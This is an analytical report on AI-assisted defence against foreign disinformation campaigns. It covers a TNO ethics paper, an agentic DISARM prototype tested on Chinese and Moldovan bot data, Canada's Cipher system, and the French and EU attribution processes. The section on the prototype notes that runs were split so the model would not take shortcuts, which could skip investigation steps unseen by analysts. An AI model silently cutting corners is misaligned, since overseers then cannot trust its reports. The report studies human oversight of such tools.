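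Readers cannot tell from the ratings which of these outcomes is worse, because the authors measured no error rates and set no thresholds between the levels. They present the table as initial ideas to start a discussion. Ten people in one defence organisation's workshops could produce a useful list of functions, but their listed fields did not include law, journalism or content moderation, and people with experience in these might have rated some functions differently. Counter-intelligence, for example, receives only a medium rating, although it can involve collecting information from private groups, and state monitoring of speech has caused serious disputes in Britain and the United States.

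The rating for counter-attack is the hardest to defend. The paper gives its only "extreme" rating to the attacker's use of psychological techniques, partly because it targets a whole population, whereas international humanitarian law requires the parties to an armed conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians. A retaliatory influence operation could also target a whole population, but the paper rates counter-attack only as high because its purpose is to deter an aggressor. Humanitarian law makes no such allowance, since it binds both sides of a war regardless of who started it. The paper acknowledges that cognitive warfare is largely ungoverned and not yet tied to this body of law, so it uses the law's principles as moral guidance. An officer deciding whether to approve a counter-operation could conclude from the rating that it needs care, but would still have to find out whether it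 was legal.

### Visible and diffuse harms

The researchers found it easy to list objections to the defender's measures but difficult to say exactly what was wrong with the attacker's. They attribute this to the kind of harm each side does. When a defender removes a post, an identifiable person immediately feels censored. An attacker's campaign may erode trust in institutions or deepen divisions until violence breaks out, but the damage is spread across society and its link to any one message is debatable. Counting complaints therefore underestimates the attacker's harm. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of the comparison does not excuse inaction, and that doing nothing could be less ethical than using countermeasures and managing their risks.

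The argument identifies a real bias, but diffuse harm is also easy to overestimate because it is hard to disprove. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) found that misinformation strongly affects beliefs but has only a modest effect on attitudes and a small average effect on what people intend to do. Few studies measured behaviour. Most of this research concerns health, and a small average can hide severe effects on a few people, but the findings do not support treating every campaign as a threat to society.

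The paper's own scenario also fits the contrast poorly, because the rumour's clearest victim was one student who received antisemitic threats. It is also not always clear which messages count as manipulation. The paper's signs of manipulation include hidden intent and the exploitation of emotions, and it applies them to a message in which Boikov supposedly blamed "a radical Jew". In Nguyen and Workman's timeline, that phrase appears in the first small account's post and in another user's message to Boikov. Boikov himself called the claim unconfirmed and asked his followers what they thought. An operator could reasonably regard this as manipulation, but would have to infer his intent from posts that he could defend as questions.

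AI-driven defence has more alternatives than the one given in the paper's conclusion, which is to give the enemy unrestricted access to people's minds. In the *Inquest into the deaths at Westfield Bondi Junction on 13 April 2024* (O'Sullivan, 2026), the state coroner recommended that the Australian Press Council consider a guideline on reporting mass casualty incidents, and that the broadcasting regulator consult on similar rules. Better checks in one newsroom might have prevented the report that seemed to confirm the rumour, without anyone monitoring a citizen's account.

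### Whether corrections backfire

Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that regulating social media without public support risks a "backfire effect", in which an attempt to correct a false belief strengthens it, citing a single study from 2016. Later research has found that such effects are uncommon. Van der Linden and colleagues call them "fairly rare" and report that corrections usually reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and that the benefit fades as people forget the correction.

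A correction might still do harm by introducing a rumour to people who had not heard it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 1,156 participants. Some participants who had not seen the original accusation read, for example, that a footballer's exclusion from a match was not due to a failed drug test. They relied on the false explanation no more than people who had read neither the accusation nor the correction, whether asked immediately or a week later. The evidence was mixed only in the third experiment, which used stories chosen to make readers sceptical of the correction.

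Researchers currently disagree about how much corrections help. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations that was not statistically significant. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) rejects that conclusion. A published reply (2025) defends the meta-analysis's distinction between the effect of corrections and the persistence of misinformation, and puts the effect of corrections at 0.39.

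A defender therefore has little reason to withhold a correction for fear of strengthening the belief. People may well resent a regulation they consider unfair, but that is a different reaction, which research on corrections barely addresses. The result about sceptical readers somewhat supports the paper's wider point that the public has to trust whoever is speaking. A correction can also hurt someone without misleading anybody. For example, a government message clearing the student by name would have shown his name to still more strangers.

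The evidence for education is encouraging but limited. Van der Linden and colleagues report that prebunking, which warns people about a false claim or a manipulative technique in advance, works for at least a week, and for three months or more with reminders. Few trials have tested it outside the laboratory. Media literacy courses of five hours or more succeed more often than those under an hour, and some courses did little for rural participants in India. Research on repetition also supports slowing a rumour early, since belief rises most during the first few exposures. But an operator knows least about whether the claim is true in those early hours, which makes the choice harder.

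### Shifting the division of work

The authors reject leaving these decisions to AI alone. They argue that it handles moral trade-offs and wider context poorly, that it could repeatedly judge the same marginalised people unfairly, and that nobody would clearly be responsible if it silenced a whistleblower. They also expect people to resist a machine that removes their posts.

They are almost as wary of decision support, both because of automation bias and because the software has already steered the decision by selecting which messages to examine closely. Explanations help only if they make the user think critically. An explanation that merely supports the machine's recommendation can make the problem worse.

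Their preferred approach is teaming, in which operators analyse some cases in depth themselves and delegate others. This reduces their workload but keeps them familiar with every part of the task. On the evening of the stabbings, software could have watched for posts that tied a private person's name to the crime while operators dealt with the more widespread claims about Muslims. Once the student's name began to spread, an operator could have taken over and called the police. At first the software would have had only a few posts to detect, from accounts with fewer than 100 followers, but the replies to the British presenter would have made the name easier to notice. The police had said early that evening that they did not know who the attacker was, so an operator could have established that the claim had no source, but probably not that it was false.

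The proposal does not settle who decides when to shift work between operators and software. If the software decides, its blind spots determine what the operator sees. If operators decide, they will be tempted to delegate most when they are busiest, and an attacker can deliberately keep them busy. The paper also does not assign its rated functions to people or machines, so an agency could not tell from it whether a person must approve every takedown. The paper concedes that AI has yet to match the way human teams work together. TNO is still working on this. In its *Time setter story* (2026), the researcher Anthia Solaki describes AI that reasons about what others know, believe or intend, and names information warfare as one possible use.

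The earlier chapter *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) treats control as something that several people exercise over a long period, both in advance and in real time. On that view, a supervisor could set rules for handovers beforehand, for example that the software may never assign itself the decision to remove a post. The operator would then have less freedom to adapt during a crisis, but overloaded staff could not hand that decision to the software.

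### Who should hold control

Van Diggelen and colleagues ask who should have control, as well as the more usual question of how much control a person has, because any defence of this kind gives somebody power over social media users. They believe such a defence can be effective and ethical only if users willingly accept the people in control. They suggest a transparent institution of an elected government, the users themselves, leaders of online communities, or some combination, but do not choose between these.

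A government can get facts from the police, and voters and courts can hold it to account, but it has an interest in the outcome. Boikov's posts accused the police of deliberately withholding the killer's name, so a government operator who slowed the posts would have been limiting criticism of the government as well as a false accusation. Users have less of a conflict of interest, and many tried to correct the rumour, but users also spread it. Community leaders know their audiences well, but Boikov was one himself, with 62,000 followers on Telegram.

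His example shows a weakness in the paper's final criterion, that the community must trust and embrace whoever controls the AI. The people most at risk from a mistake may not belong to that community. The student needed protection from Boikov's followers, and their trust in the decision-maker would not have helped him. A combined arrangement could address this by having the police confirm facts, the platform act on posts, and an independent body hear complaints from both people whose posts the platform restricts and people accused in posts.

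## AI agents that help analysts investigate manipulation campaigns

The Dutch and Australian researchers wanted operators to study some cases closely and delegate others to software, but they did not build that software. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Fernandez Toledano et al., 2026) describes a working prototype built by a team from Taiwan, Belgium, Ukraine and Norway. It uses an AI agent, which is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, decides what to do next and uses tools such as a database. The agent looks for signs of manipulation in social media data and describes its findings in the vocabulary of the DISARM framework. People still have to collect the data, judge who is behind a campaign and decide on a response.

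### How DISARM describes a campaign

Work on DISARM began in 2017, and it launched in 2019 as AMITT, according to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*. It was modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods. Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* describes the current version, 1.6.1, which divides an influence operation into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. The phases contain 16 tactics, which are the operation's goals at each stage. Within the tactics are 103 techniques, which are concrete actions, and 288 more detailed sub-techniques. Each entry has a code. For example, T0085 is writing text, and T0085.001 is writing it with AI.

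Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that investigates disinformation, used DISARM codes to describe the tactics of Sprinter, a network of pro-Kremlin accounts on X. The investigators found only two account IDs behind several names, which showed that the owners had renamed some accounts that seemed to have been suspended. Debunk.org coded the renaming as T0128.005, the AI-written posts as T0085.001 and the appeals for donations as T0017. An analyst in another country can count the same codes across many cases without reading every report. In 2023 the EU and the United States made DISARM part of a common standard for sharing information about FIMI.

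DISARM codes do not show who sponsored an operation, because unrelated operations can use the same techniques. They also do not measure reach or harm, and *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (2025) points out that DISARM has no standard severity score like the one for software vulnerabilities. Two analysts can file the same behaviour under different codes, and the codes change between versions. T0090, for creating inauthentic accounts, appears in older Debunk.org reports but not in the current list. The practical obstacle is the labour of assigning codes, which experts normally do by hand and which Tseng and colleagues want to speed up.

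### One technique from start to finish

The prototype runs on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. It uses a single model, rather than a team of agents, which works through 15 rounds. Each round starts as a fresh process and reads the full record of the earlier ones, which keeps the model from drifting from its instructions. The researchers wrote those instructions in ordinary language, so an analyst can change them without programming.

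In the first round, the agent explores the data without looking for anomalies. It counts the posts and accounts and notes the period they cover. The researchers wanted a neutral picture of the data before the catalogue could influence how the agent interprets it.

From the second round on, the agent chooses a DISARM technique to investigate. It weighs untried techniques against those that have already produced promising signs, and it favours those it can test with a database query. The paper's example is T0049, flooding the information space. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0049* defines this as filling sources such as social media feeds with a high volume of inauthentic content, which can drown out opponents or make legitimate information harder to find.

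The agent then decides what evidence flooding would leave, such as comments bunched together in time. It hypothesises that if someone is flooding the Telegram channels, the number of comments in some hours will be more than three standard deviations from the average. It plans to extract the time of every comment, count comments per hour, measure how concentrated they are and compare the result with an even spread. It writes and runs the database query, and the finding gets a score from 0 to 10 for the strength of the signal, with 7 or higher counting as a pass. The agent moves towards techniques it has not tried after repeated failures, and investigates further when the signal is strong.

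An even spread is a poor baseline for this test. People sleep at night and comment when news breaks, so a minister's resignation could produce the same bursts of comments as a bot campaign. A high score would show that something unusual happened in those hours, but not who caused it.

The next step therefore splits the finding into at most three separate claims that software can check. One claim might be that accounts posting at least 50 comments in an hour belong to the operation. The software turns the claim into a database condition, finds every account that meets it, and compares them with labels that human investigators assigned earlier. The table shows how this could look in the Moldovan data described below, which contain 30,297 accounts, 584 of them labelled as bots. The claim and the number of matching accounts in the table are invented.

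| | Labelled as a bot | Not labelled as a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Account matches the claim | 120 | 180 |
| Account does not match | 464 | 29,533 |

Among the matching accounts, the odds of being a bot are 120 to 180, or about 0.67. Among the other accounts, they are 464 to 29,533, or about 0.016. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 42. A claim passes if its odds ratio is at least 3, the result is statistically significant (p < 0.05), and the claim states its threshold explicitly. Experts then review the claims that pass.

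The invented claim passes easily, although the investigators did not consider 180 of its 300 accounts to be bots. A much weaker claim that matched 1,000 accounts, only 53 of them bots, would also pass, with an odds ratio just above 3. A pass is a good reason for an analyst to examine a group of accounts, but a very poor reason to remove them.

### Two campaigns with known accounts

Tseng and colleagues tested the agent on two campaigns that had such labels. One attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman and dissident, on X, in data from 2017 to 2019. The platform had identified the accounts as part of Chinese state-backed operations. For comparison, the dataset includes ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags on the same days. The researchers kept only Mandarin posts about the campaign and discarded very short ones.

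The other campaign targeted Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. OpenMinds, a research group, monitored 88 political and news channels on Telegram with open comment sections. In a report reprinted by Kyiv Post, it identified 462 bots that had posted 62,229 comments between 1 July and 15 September, mostly attacks on President Maia Sandu and the governing party. Three-quarters of the bots also criticised Ukraine's president in Russian and Ukrainian channels. This is part of the evidence that Russia controlled them. AI wrote the bots' comments to suit each post. For example, all 13 comments under a notice about rain in the town of Comrat came from bots that tried to use the weather to criticise Sandu.

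OpenMinds kept collecting data until the end of September and raised its count to 584 bots. The bots posted 3,797 comments on election day, the most on any day OpenMinds monitored, according to Odessa Journal's *How Kremlin bots attacked Moldova on election day*. Tseng and colleagues used this larger dataset.

| | Guo Wengui, X | Moldova, Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 774 | 30,297 |
| Labelled as part of the operation | 617 (80%) | 584 (2%) |
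| Posts or comments | 40,863 | 595,814 |
| Of these, from the operation | 38,927 (95%) | 86,448 (15%) |
| Claims that passed | 8 of 42 (19%) | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Rounds with at least one pass | 5 of 14 (36%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

Across both datasets, 24 of 84 claims passed (29%). The paper's headline figure, a 50% pass rate for techniques, is higher because a round counts as a success if at least one of its three claims passes. The agent lists patterns but has no rule for combining them into a verdict on an account, so neither figure measures its accuracy, and the results do not show what share of the 584 bots it would have caught.

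The higher rate for Moldova also does not show that the agent is better at finding Russian bots than Chinese ones. Four-fifths of the accounts in the Chinese data were hostile, so a claim that matches only a few accounts can hardly reach statistical significance. A claim that matched ten accounts, all hostile, would fail, because ten accounts picked at random would all be hostile about one time in ten. The same result would pass in the Moldovan data.

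### What the agent found and missed

On Telegram, the agent's patterns matched more than 30 accounts that the human-led investigation had missed and whose behaviour was consistent with automation or coordination. These would add about 5% to the number of known bots. OpenMinds had not labelled the accounts as bots, so the statistical check would have counted them as errors, and it took a person to recognise them as new finds. Tseng and colleagues do not report how many innocent accounts the experts had to review to find them, which an agency would need to know to plan its staffing.

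The main finding in the Chinese data was a burst of new accounts in August 2018, which analysts had already spotted by hand. Of the accounts created that month, 97% belonged to the operation, but 80% of all accounts in the dataset were hostile. Across X, where many ordinary people also opened accounts that month, an account's creation date alone would be very weak evidence that it was hostile.

The agent missed some obvious evidence. It did not detect pairs of Chinese accounts that repeatedly shared the same posts within about ten minutes of each other over several days, a standard sign of coordination. In Moldova, it missed accounts that stayed active for many days in a row and repeated links to an AI-generated video attacking Sandu. OpenMinds had found that 118 of the 462 bots in its original set were dedicated to spreading that video.

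Other patterns were real but weak. The bots' comments were shorter than average, drew fewer reactions and were sometimes duplicates. These signs helped experts judge borderline accounts, but ordinary users also repeat short comments and emojis. Duplication is also becoming less useful as a sign, since OpenMinds found that 95% of the bots' comments were unique. The agent cannot use behavioural patterns to tell apart two bot farms working at the same time, even if they oppose each other, or to tell bots from people paid to post. A defender would need to make these distinctions before accusing anyone publicly.

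The 15 rounds took about 35 minutes of computing time and cost $11.40, so an agency could afford to repeat the analysis every day. The researchers split the process into several runs to stop the model from taking shortcuts. Shortcuts would also matter in live use, because an analyst who sees only the final list might not notice that the agent had skipped part of the investigation.

### Validation without labels

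The statistical check runs only when accounts have already been labelled hostile or innocent. In a live operation those labels don't exist yet, since the purpose of the investigation is to produce them. The agent can still explore, form hypotheses, query the database and split its findings into claims, but the claims go to the analyst unchecked. The remaining measure of quality is the signal score, which the pipeline gives to its own findings.

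In the tests, the labels ruled out 60 of the 84 claims. If the agent performed equally well on a new, unlabelled campaign, the analyst would receive five bad claims for every two good ones, with no indication of which were which. Labelling a random sample of accounts would be slow, because a sample of 500 from the Moldovan data would contain only about ten bots. The analyst could more quickly read 50 of the accounts that match each claim and estimate how many look genuine. This would expose the worst claims, but not the bots that every claim had missed.

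Existing labels also reflect the assumptions of whoever made them. OpenMinds looked for accounts with high volume, regular timing, repetition and activity across several channels, then checked them by hand. Validation against these labels rewards an agent for finding the same patterns and counts a new kind of bot as an innocent user.

Researchers have proposed other sources of labels. *TeleTwin* (2026) simulates discussion on Telegram during a crisis, so the experimenters know which accounts are hostile because they created them. A simulation could include tactics that past investigators never looked for, but a detector that succeeds in it might still fail on real people. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026) suggests a dataset of posts that annotators have labelled as FIMI or not. This would help detectors recognise wording and themes, but FIMI is defined by conduct,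 and a single post often doesn't show whether a foreign service had it posted.

Attackers can use the same tools. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) cites Tseng and colleagues' work as an example of a defensive design that could be misused. An attacker could, for instance, run a similar agent on a planned campaign and change whatever it flagged. The attacker would have perfect labels, since they know which accounts are theirs.

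### Traceable findings and the analyst's role

Tseng and colleagues present the agent as a way to speed up staff work while experts validate, interpret and put the findings in context. They expect it to reduce automation bias because it must justify each label with a named technique and leaves a trail from the raw posts to the conclusion. This is plausible, since an analyst who doubted the flooding claim could open the query, see that it compared comments with an even spread, and reject the claim.

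However, the study did not test this argument. The experiments measured how well the claims matched the labels. Nobody compared analysts with and without the trail, or planted a false finding to see whether reviewers would catch it. An official code and a significance test could also make a weak finding look more solid than it is, especially to a commander who does not know how low the passing threshold was.

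The study also did not test whether the agent picks the right DISARM code. A claim about bursts passes if the matching accounts are hostile, whichever code the agent gave it. The researchers hope that the tool will reduce differences in how allied countries interpret the same campaign. To test this, they would have to run it several times on the same data and compare its codes across runs and with those of experienced analysts.

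The analyst has limited control because everything before the final review runs without a person. Fourteen rounds can cover at most 14 of the 391 techniques and sub-techniques in the current catalogue. Many of the others, such as those in the planning phase, leave no trace in a set of comments, but the agent still selects which of the testable ones to ignore. Someone who knew about the Sandu video could have told the agent to look for shared links. Pausing after the first round so that the analyst could choose a few of the techniques would take minutes and make better use of what the analyst knows.

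Few other projects have tested this kind of control. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review published in July, compared AI systems for investigations that use public sources. None of the systems included or evaluated a form of human oversight that had been shown to work. The tests were simpler than real operations, with no hostile inputs and no analysts to review the quality of the output, and the system with the most complete design had no quantitative evaluation. The review recommends that people check the work at defined points and that the software record where each piece of evidence came from. The prototype already does much of this recording, but it has only one point where people check the work.

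### Canada's Cipher

Cipher, a Canadian system, is already in regular use. It scans foreign media sites for dubious claims, which a human fact-checker then assesses, according to Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026). Cipher began as a research project under the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, led by Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina and Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta. In October 2025 they and Cody Buntain of the University of Maryland founded a company to develop it commercially.

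*Decision Making and National Unity Under Threat* (Kolga, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cipher works. The system collects public material from news sites, social media and forums, groups it into themes, and looks for signs of coordination or unusual amplification. It interprets the results using "personas", models that contain experts' assumptions about particular actors, subjects and tactics. It does not attribute campaigns automatically. Analysts review its output and consider the quality of the sources, the strength of the evidence and other possible explanations.

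This gives humans more influence than in the DISARM prototype, at least in principle, because experts shape the software's assumptions as well as check its conclusions. The first user was Marcus Kolga, who runs the monitoring organisation DisinfoWatch and has 20 years of experience reporting on foreign interference. He said in The Kyiv Independent's *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe* that an analysis that used to take half a day to a day now took a few hours, and he called Cipher "scarily accurate".

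Kolga's experience gives his account weight, particularly on the time saved, but it is one user's impression. He also co-wrote the 2026 report with McQuinn, Cipher's chief executive, and BetaKit's *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism* names him among the experts who inform the algorithm and review its output. Experts are likely to find software's conclusions convincing if it contains their own assumptions. The Moldovan labels have a similar weakness, but outsiders can at least read the failure rates in that case.

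One of McQuinn's examples shows why agreement with one expert is not enough. Cipher flagged a Russian outlet for reporting that Alberta was moving towards independence. The February article calls this claim factually incorrect because no process of separation was under way. But separatists were holding events and had reportedly met American officials, and by May Kolga and colleagues were predicting false stories about a referendum campaign and the verification of a petition. Two competent fact-checkers could disagree about whether the Russian report was false, because the answer depends on what "moving towards" means.

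The grant recipients promised to "develop and rigorously evaluate" a proof of concept, according to the University of Maryland's *New grant with Cody Buntain, CAIDAC, and the Canadian Institute*. The Kyiv Independent reports that Cipher has passed its testing stage, but gives no accuracy figures. No independent evaluation appears to have been published by early December 2026. A useful evaluation would give the same material to analysts with and without Cipher, include harmless stories that resemble Russian ones, and have people outside the project judge the results.

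Clifton van der Linden, a political scientist at McMaster University whose lab is developing its own detection platform, told BetaKit that he is more broadly wary of giving one technology the authority to judge what is true. People set its parameters, he said, and a company with a profit motive or government influence may not set them in the public interest. McQuinn similarly asks whether Cipher's American competitors would expose their own government. The question also applies to Cipher, since it hopes to sell its service to Canadian federal departments.

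Human review does not fully answer this objection. In February 2026 Cipher analysed only Russian campaigns, so a reviewer who checked every alert that month would have seen no disinformation from the United States. A few months later, McQuinn told BetaKit that most disinformation about Alberta was coming from the United States.

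## How France and the European Union build a case against a foreign campaign

Cipher's owners and advisers choose which countries and subjects it watches. In France, a decree determines much of that choice for VIGINUM, the government service that investigates foreign digital interference. VIGINUM belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which answers to the prime minister. The EEAS does similar work for the European Union and monitors campaigns worldwide. Both services gather evidence about a campaign before they know who runs it, and governments decide on the most serious responses.

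### What VIGINUM may collect

VIGINUM grew out of a task force that the government set up after the murder of the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in 2020, according to the French government's *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l’information d’origine étrangère*. Decree 2021-922 of 13 July 2021 created the service to detect and describe foreign digital interference. Decree 2021-1587 of 7 December 2021 authorised it to process personal data automatically. VIGINUM says in a report on AI that it analyses publicly accessible content on online platforms.

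VIGINUM uses only open sources. It is not an intelligence service, and the legal provisions on intelligence techniques do not apply to it. Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, set out these limits at a hearing on 28 April 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2026).

In early 2026, a single decree replaced the original two. Until then, VIGINUM could collect data only from social networks with more than 5 million unique visitors a month. The new decree drops that threshold because, according to Roche, some operations start on very small platforms. It also lets VIGINUM keep data slightly longer, because foreign actors now build networks meant to last.

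The case for early detection is reasonable, but the old threshold also kept the service out of small online communities. Roche described some of the newly covered platforms as more closed. The restriction to open sources therefore matters more now, and someone has to decide whether, for example, a forum that anyone can join by registering counts as open.

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, approved the new decree and oversees the service. An ethics and scientific committee also gained wider powers to supervise VIGINUM's daily work, including data collection, and now publishes an opinion on the annual activity report.

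The restriction to foreign interference, which Roche argued protects the French from mass surveillance of what they say to each other, does so only in part. VIGINUM often cannot know that an operation is foreign until it has collected the posts, many of which will come from French citizens. In the early stages, the CNIL and the committee protect them better.

### Four criteria that a case must meet

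Under the 2021 decree, a case counts as foreign digital interference only if it meets four criteria. The operation must be capable of harming the fundamental interests of the nation. It must make claims that are manifestly inaccurate or misleading. It must spread these claims, or try to, in a way that is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate. A foreign actor, state or non-state, must be involved directly or indirectly.

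Software is most useful for measuring how the claims spread. It can count posts, compare their timing and find accounts that always share the same links. Analysts have to judge whether a rumour about one mayoral candidate threatens the fundamental interests of the nation, which is a legal and political question that software cannot settle. They also have to decide whether a claim is misleading or merely one-sided, and whether a foreign connection is strong enough to count.

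A witness told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale that artificial amplification and seriousness are the essential criteria, and that the falsity of the content matters less. This keeps VIGINUM from having to rule on every political argument, but its analysts must still consider falsity, and in this respect the French definition is narrower than the European one. If a hidden foreign network used bots to push an authentic leaked document, the EEAS could treat the operation as FIMI, while VIGINUM would first have to show that the network had presented the document misleadingly.

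Campaigns that use real people are also hard to fit into the definition. Another witness before the Assemblée nationale described a rise in manipulation by authentic accounts without artificial amplification. Dark Clark would have been hard to classify too, since much of its influence came through real employees, schools and news outlets. The foreign ministry handles open attacks by foreign states and answers some of them through an X account called French Response.

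VIGINUM also has to separate operations run only for profit from those intended to threaten public debate. InCyber, a trade publication, reports that VIGINUM's June 2026 review of election protection describes an "interference economy" in which intermediaries sell interference to clients. A network that posts false stories for advertising revenue can be foreign, automated and massive, so whether the state pursues it may depend on how grave the threat is judged to be.

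### Grouping traces before naming a sponsor

VIGINUM and the EEAS organise their evidence into information manipulation sets, each grouping traces that seem to come from one actor. In its report on three years of Russian operations, VIGINUM summarises the main sets it observed. The EEAS agreed to adopt the same framework in 2025, according to its review of its activities (EEAS, 2026). That year the two services and the British foreign ministry published a joint investigation of African Initiative, a Russian news agency active in Africa.

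Scala (2026) points out in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* that the idea resembles a practice in cybersecurity. Analysts there group break-ins that share tools and habits into an "intrusion set", which they may track without knowing who the hackers are.

Operation Overload, which sends fabricated stories to fact-checkers, shows how the grouping works. The EEAS describes "seeder" accounts on X and Bluesky that publish a fake video and "amplifier" accounts that then reshare it. The operation produced more than 700 videos in 2025, as many as 20 in one day. An analyst who finds a new video that impersonates a news outlet and spreads by the same two steps has good reason to add it to the set. The EEAS considers Overload aligned with Russia but has not attributed it to anyone. It does name two companies under EU sanctions, the Social Design Agency and Struktura,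 as the operators of Doppelgänger, which impersonates news outlets such as *Der Spiegel*.

A set lets defenders act while the sponsor is still unknown. A platform can remove the amplifier accounts, and fact-checkers can learn to recognise the videos. Each new incident also adds evidence that may later identify the operator.

Analysts risk grouping unrelated operations together. The EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that had amplified both Overload, which is aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. It attributes the overlap to different operations sometimes hiring the same infrastructure. Anyone who had grouped the posts by their amplifiers alone would have merged the two operations. Grouping is safer when it uses several kinds of trace, such as subjects, video style and website registration, as well as the accounts.

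The same caution applies to the EEAS's map of FIMI channels. The map links two channels when they appear in the same incident, and the EEAS reads dense links as a sign of frequent coordination. But one channel may have copied the other without any coordination. The EEAS itself describes most sharing between Russian and Chinese outlets as opportunistic.

### AI in the EU's 2025 figures

In the same report, the EEAS's fourth on FIMI threats, 147 of the 540 incidents in 2025 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 in 2024. Operators used it to write and translate articles, generate comments for fake accounts, clone voices and produce images. The EEAS also suspects that Portal Kombat, a Russian network of websites, floods the internet with low-quality text to influence what chatbots learn.

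Using more AI did not generally make operations more influential. The EEAS found that much of the material was low quality and that few real users engaged with it. It cites the videos of Overload and Storm-1516, another Russian operation, as examples that average viewers could easily recognise as fake. But it also calls Storm-1516 the only set on its map that could attract real engagement and enter authentic public debates. The share of incidents involving AI is therefore a poor guide to which operations deserve an analyst's time.

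The sample also relies heavily on X, which supplied 88% of the roughly 43,000 pieces of content the EEAS recorded on 19 platforms. This is partly because X gives easier access to data than most large platforms. The EEAS attributed incidents only to Russia and China. It left 65% unattributed, though it saw signs that these were coordinated with Russian or Chinese networks. The figures cannot show how much interference came from elsewhere.

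AI may also make sets harder to assemble. Scala notes that a language model can word one accusation in many ways, which defeats a search for duplicate text. Mako (2026), in *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move*, expects AI agents to also change tactics as their targets react. Mako argues that European rules, including the EU AI Act, focus on platforms and individual pieces of content and do not cover coordination between agents. This criticism applies less to the analysts, who already study behaviour. But a set depends on recurring habits, and an agent that kept changing its habits would leave fewer to find.

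### Rokh Solis, from detection to publication

VIGINUM's investigation of Rokh Solis began during the campaign for the French municipal elections of March 2026. The government had prepared for interference. From early February, a coordination network met every week to review VIGINUM's findings, even when VIGINUM had found nothing. Its members came from the SGDSN, VIGINUM, the interior ministry, the government's general secretariat, the broadcasting regulator and the commission that audits campaign accounts. The ethics committee that oversees VIGINUM also took part, which let it object early but meant it might later have to assess the work of a body it sat on.

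In March VIGINUM detected a set it had not seen before, built around a network of websites, and named it Rokh Solis. Investigators then examined the infrastructure behind the sites and found a wide range of tools for artificial amplification, linked to operations against the municipal elections. They also found links to an Israeli business angel (a private investor in young companies).

IRIS (2026), a French think tank, lists the technical evidence of foreign involvement. Some websites had Hebrew characters in their metadata. Some social media accounts were in Israel, and some had shared posts associated with ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation. VIGINUM also drew on its knowledge of the Israeli information environment, but wrote only that Rokh Solis "could" share characteristics with other activity.

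In a case like this, software can collect the pages, extract their metadata and show which accounts share which links, but people have to decide what the results mean. Hebrew characters might come from an Israeli operator, a web designer who worked for someone else, or a rival who planted them. An account's apparent location can be false, and anyone can share an ELNET post. The traces are stronger evidence together because one innocent explanation would have to cover all of them, though a careful impostor could have faked them all.

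IRIS's conclusion refers to a foreign actor located in Israel, who does not necessarily work for the Israeli government. If Rokh Solis belongs to the interference economy, its client could be in another country, including France.

VIGINUM published its technical report on 11 June, more than two months after the March vote and too late to help voters. The investigators had far more time than an analyst with thirty minutes to check a cluster of accounts, and they examined the gravity of the operation as well as its origin. The final chapter deals with harm to the fundamental interests of the nation. The state also lacked one of its faster tools during the campaign, because French law lets a judge issue an emergency order against false information before national elections but not before municipal ones. Roche suggested that parliament consider extending this power to municipal elections.

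### Who accuses a foreign state

VIGINUM's technical findings do not by themselves commit France to an accusation. VIGINUM runs an interministerial committee, COLMI, that brings together the administrations involved. According to Confrontations Europe (2024), COLMI's work was decisive when France chose to denounce two Russian operations, RRN and Portal Kombat, and VIGINUM's technical reports made the denunciations possible. The foreign minister has used the SGDSN's work several times to denounce campaigns. In its national strategy, France also promises a common doctrine for choosing between technical, diplomatic and judicial responses.

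Politicians have reasons to hesitate even when the evidence is good. At an earlier hearing of the Assemblée nationale, a former head of the SGDSN recalled telling his Russian counterpart that a Russian service was behind cyberattacks on French administrations. He said the usual response to such a complaint is to ask for proof. If France supplies it, the attackers can correct their methods and avoid detection next time.

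VIGINUM publishes its evidence so that journalists and researchers can check it, which makes it more credible than an unsupported accusation. But anyone planning a similar operation can also learn from it to remove Hebrew characters from the metadata.

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, can link an operation to an actor, but only the Council, which represents the member states, can impose sanctions. The Council considers intelligence and diplomatic interests as well as attribution, and it must decide unanimously, so one government can block sanctions however strong the evidence is. By March 2026 it had sanctioned about 150 people and organisations for foreign information manipulation and interference under its regime on Ukraine's territorial integrity, and more than 50 under a newer regime against Russian destabilisation. Sanctions are political decisions, so they do not carry the weight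 of a criminal conviction.

Other responses require less certainty about the sponsor. A platform only needs to show that accounts broke its rules. TikTok, for example, acted against more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts around the Moldovan election in September 2025. Police need evidence of a crime, such as fraud or illegal financing, but do not have to prove that a foreign government ordered it. How much evidence an analyst needs therefore depends on the response it has to support.

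### Scala's standard for acting under uncertainty

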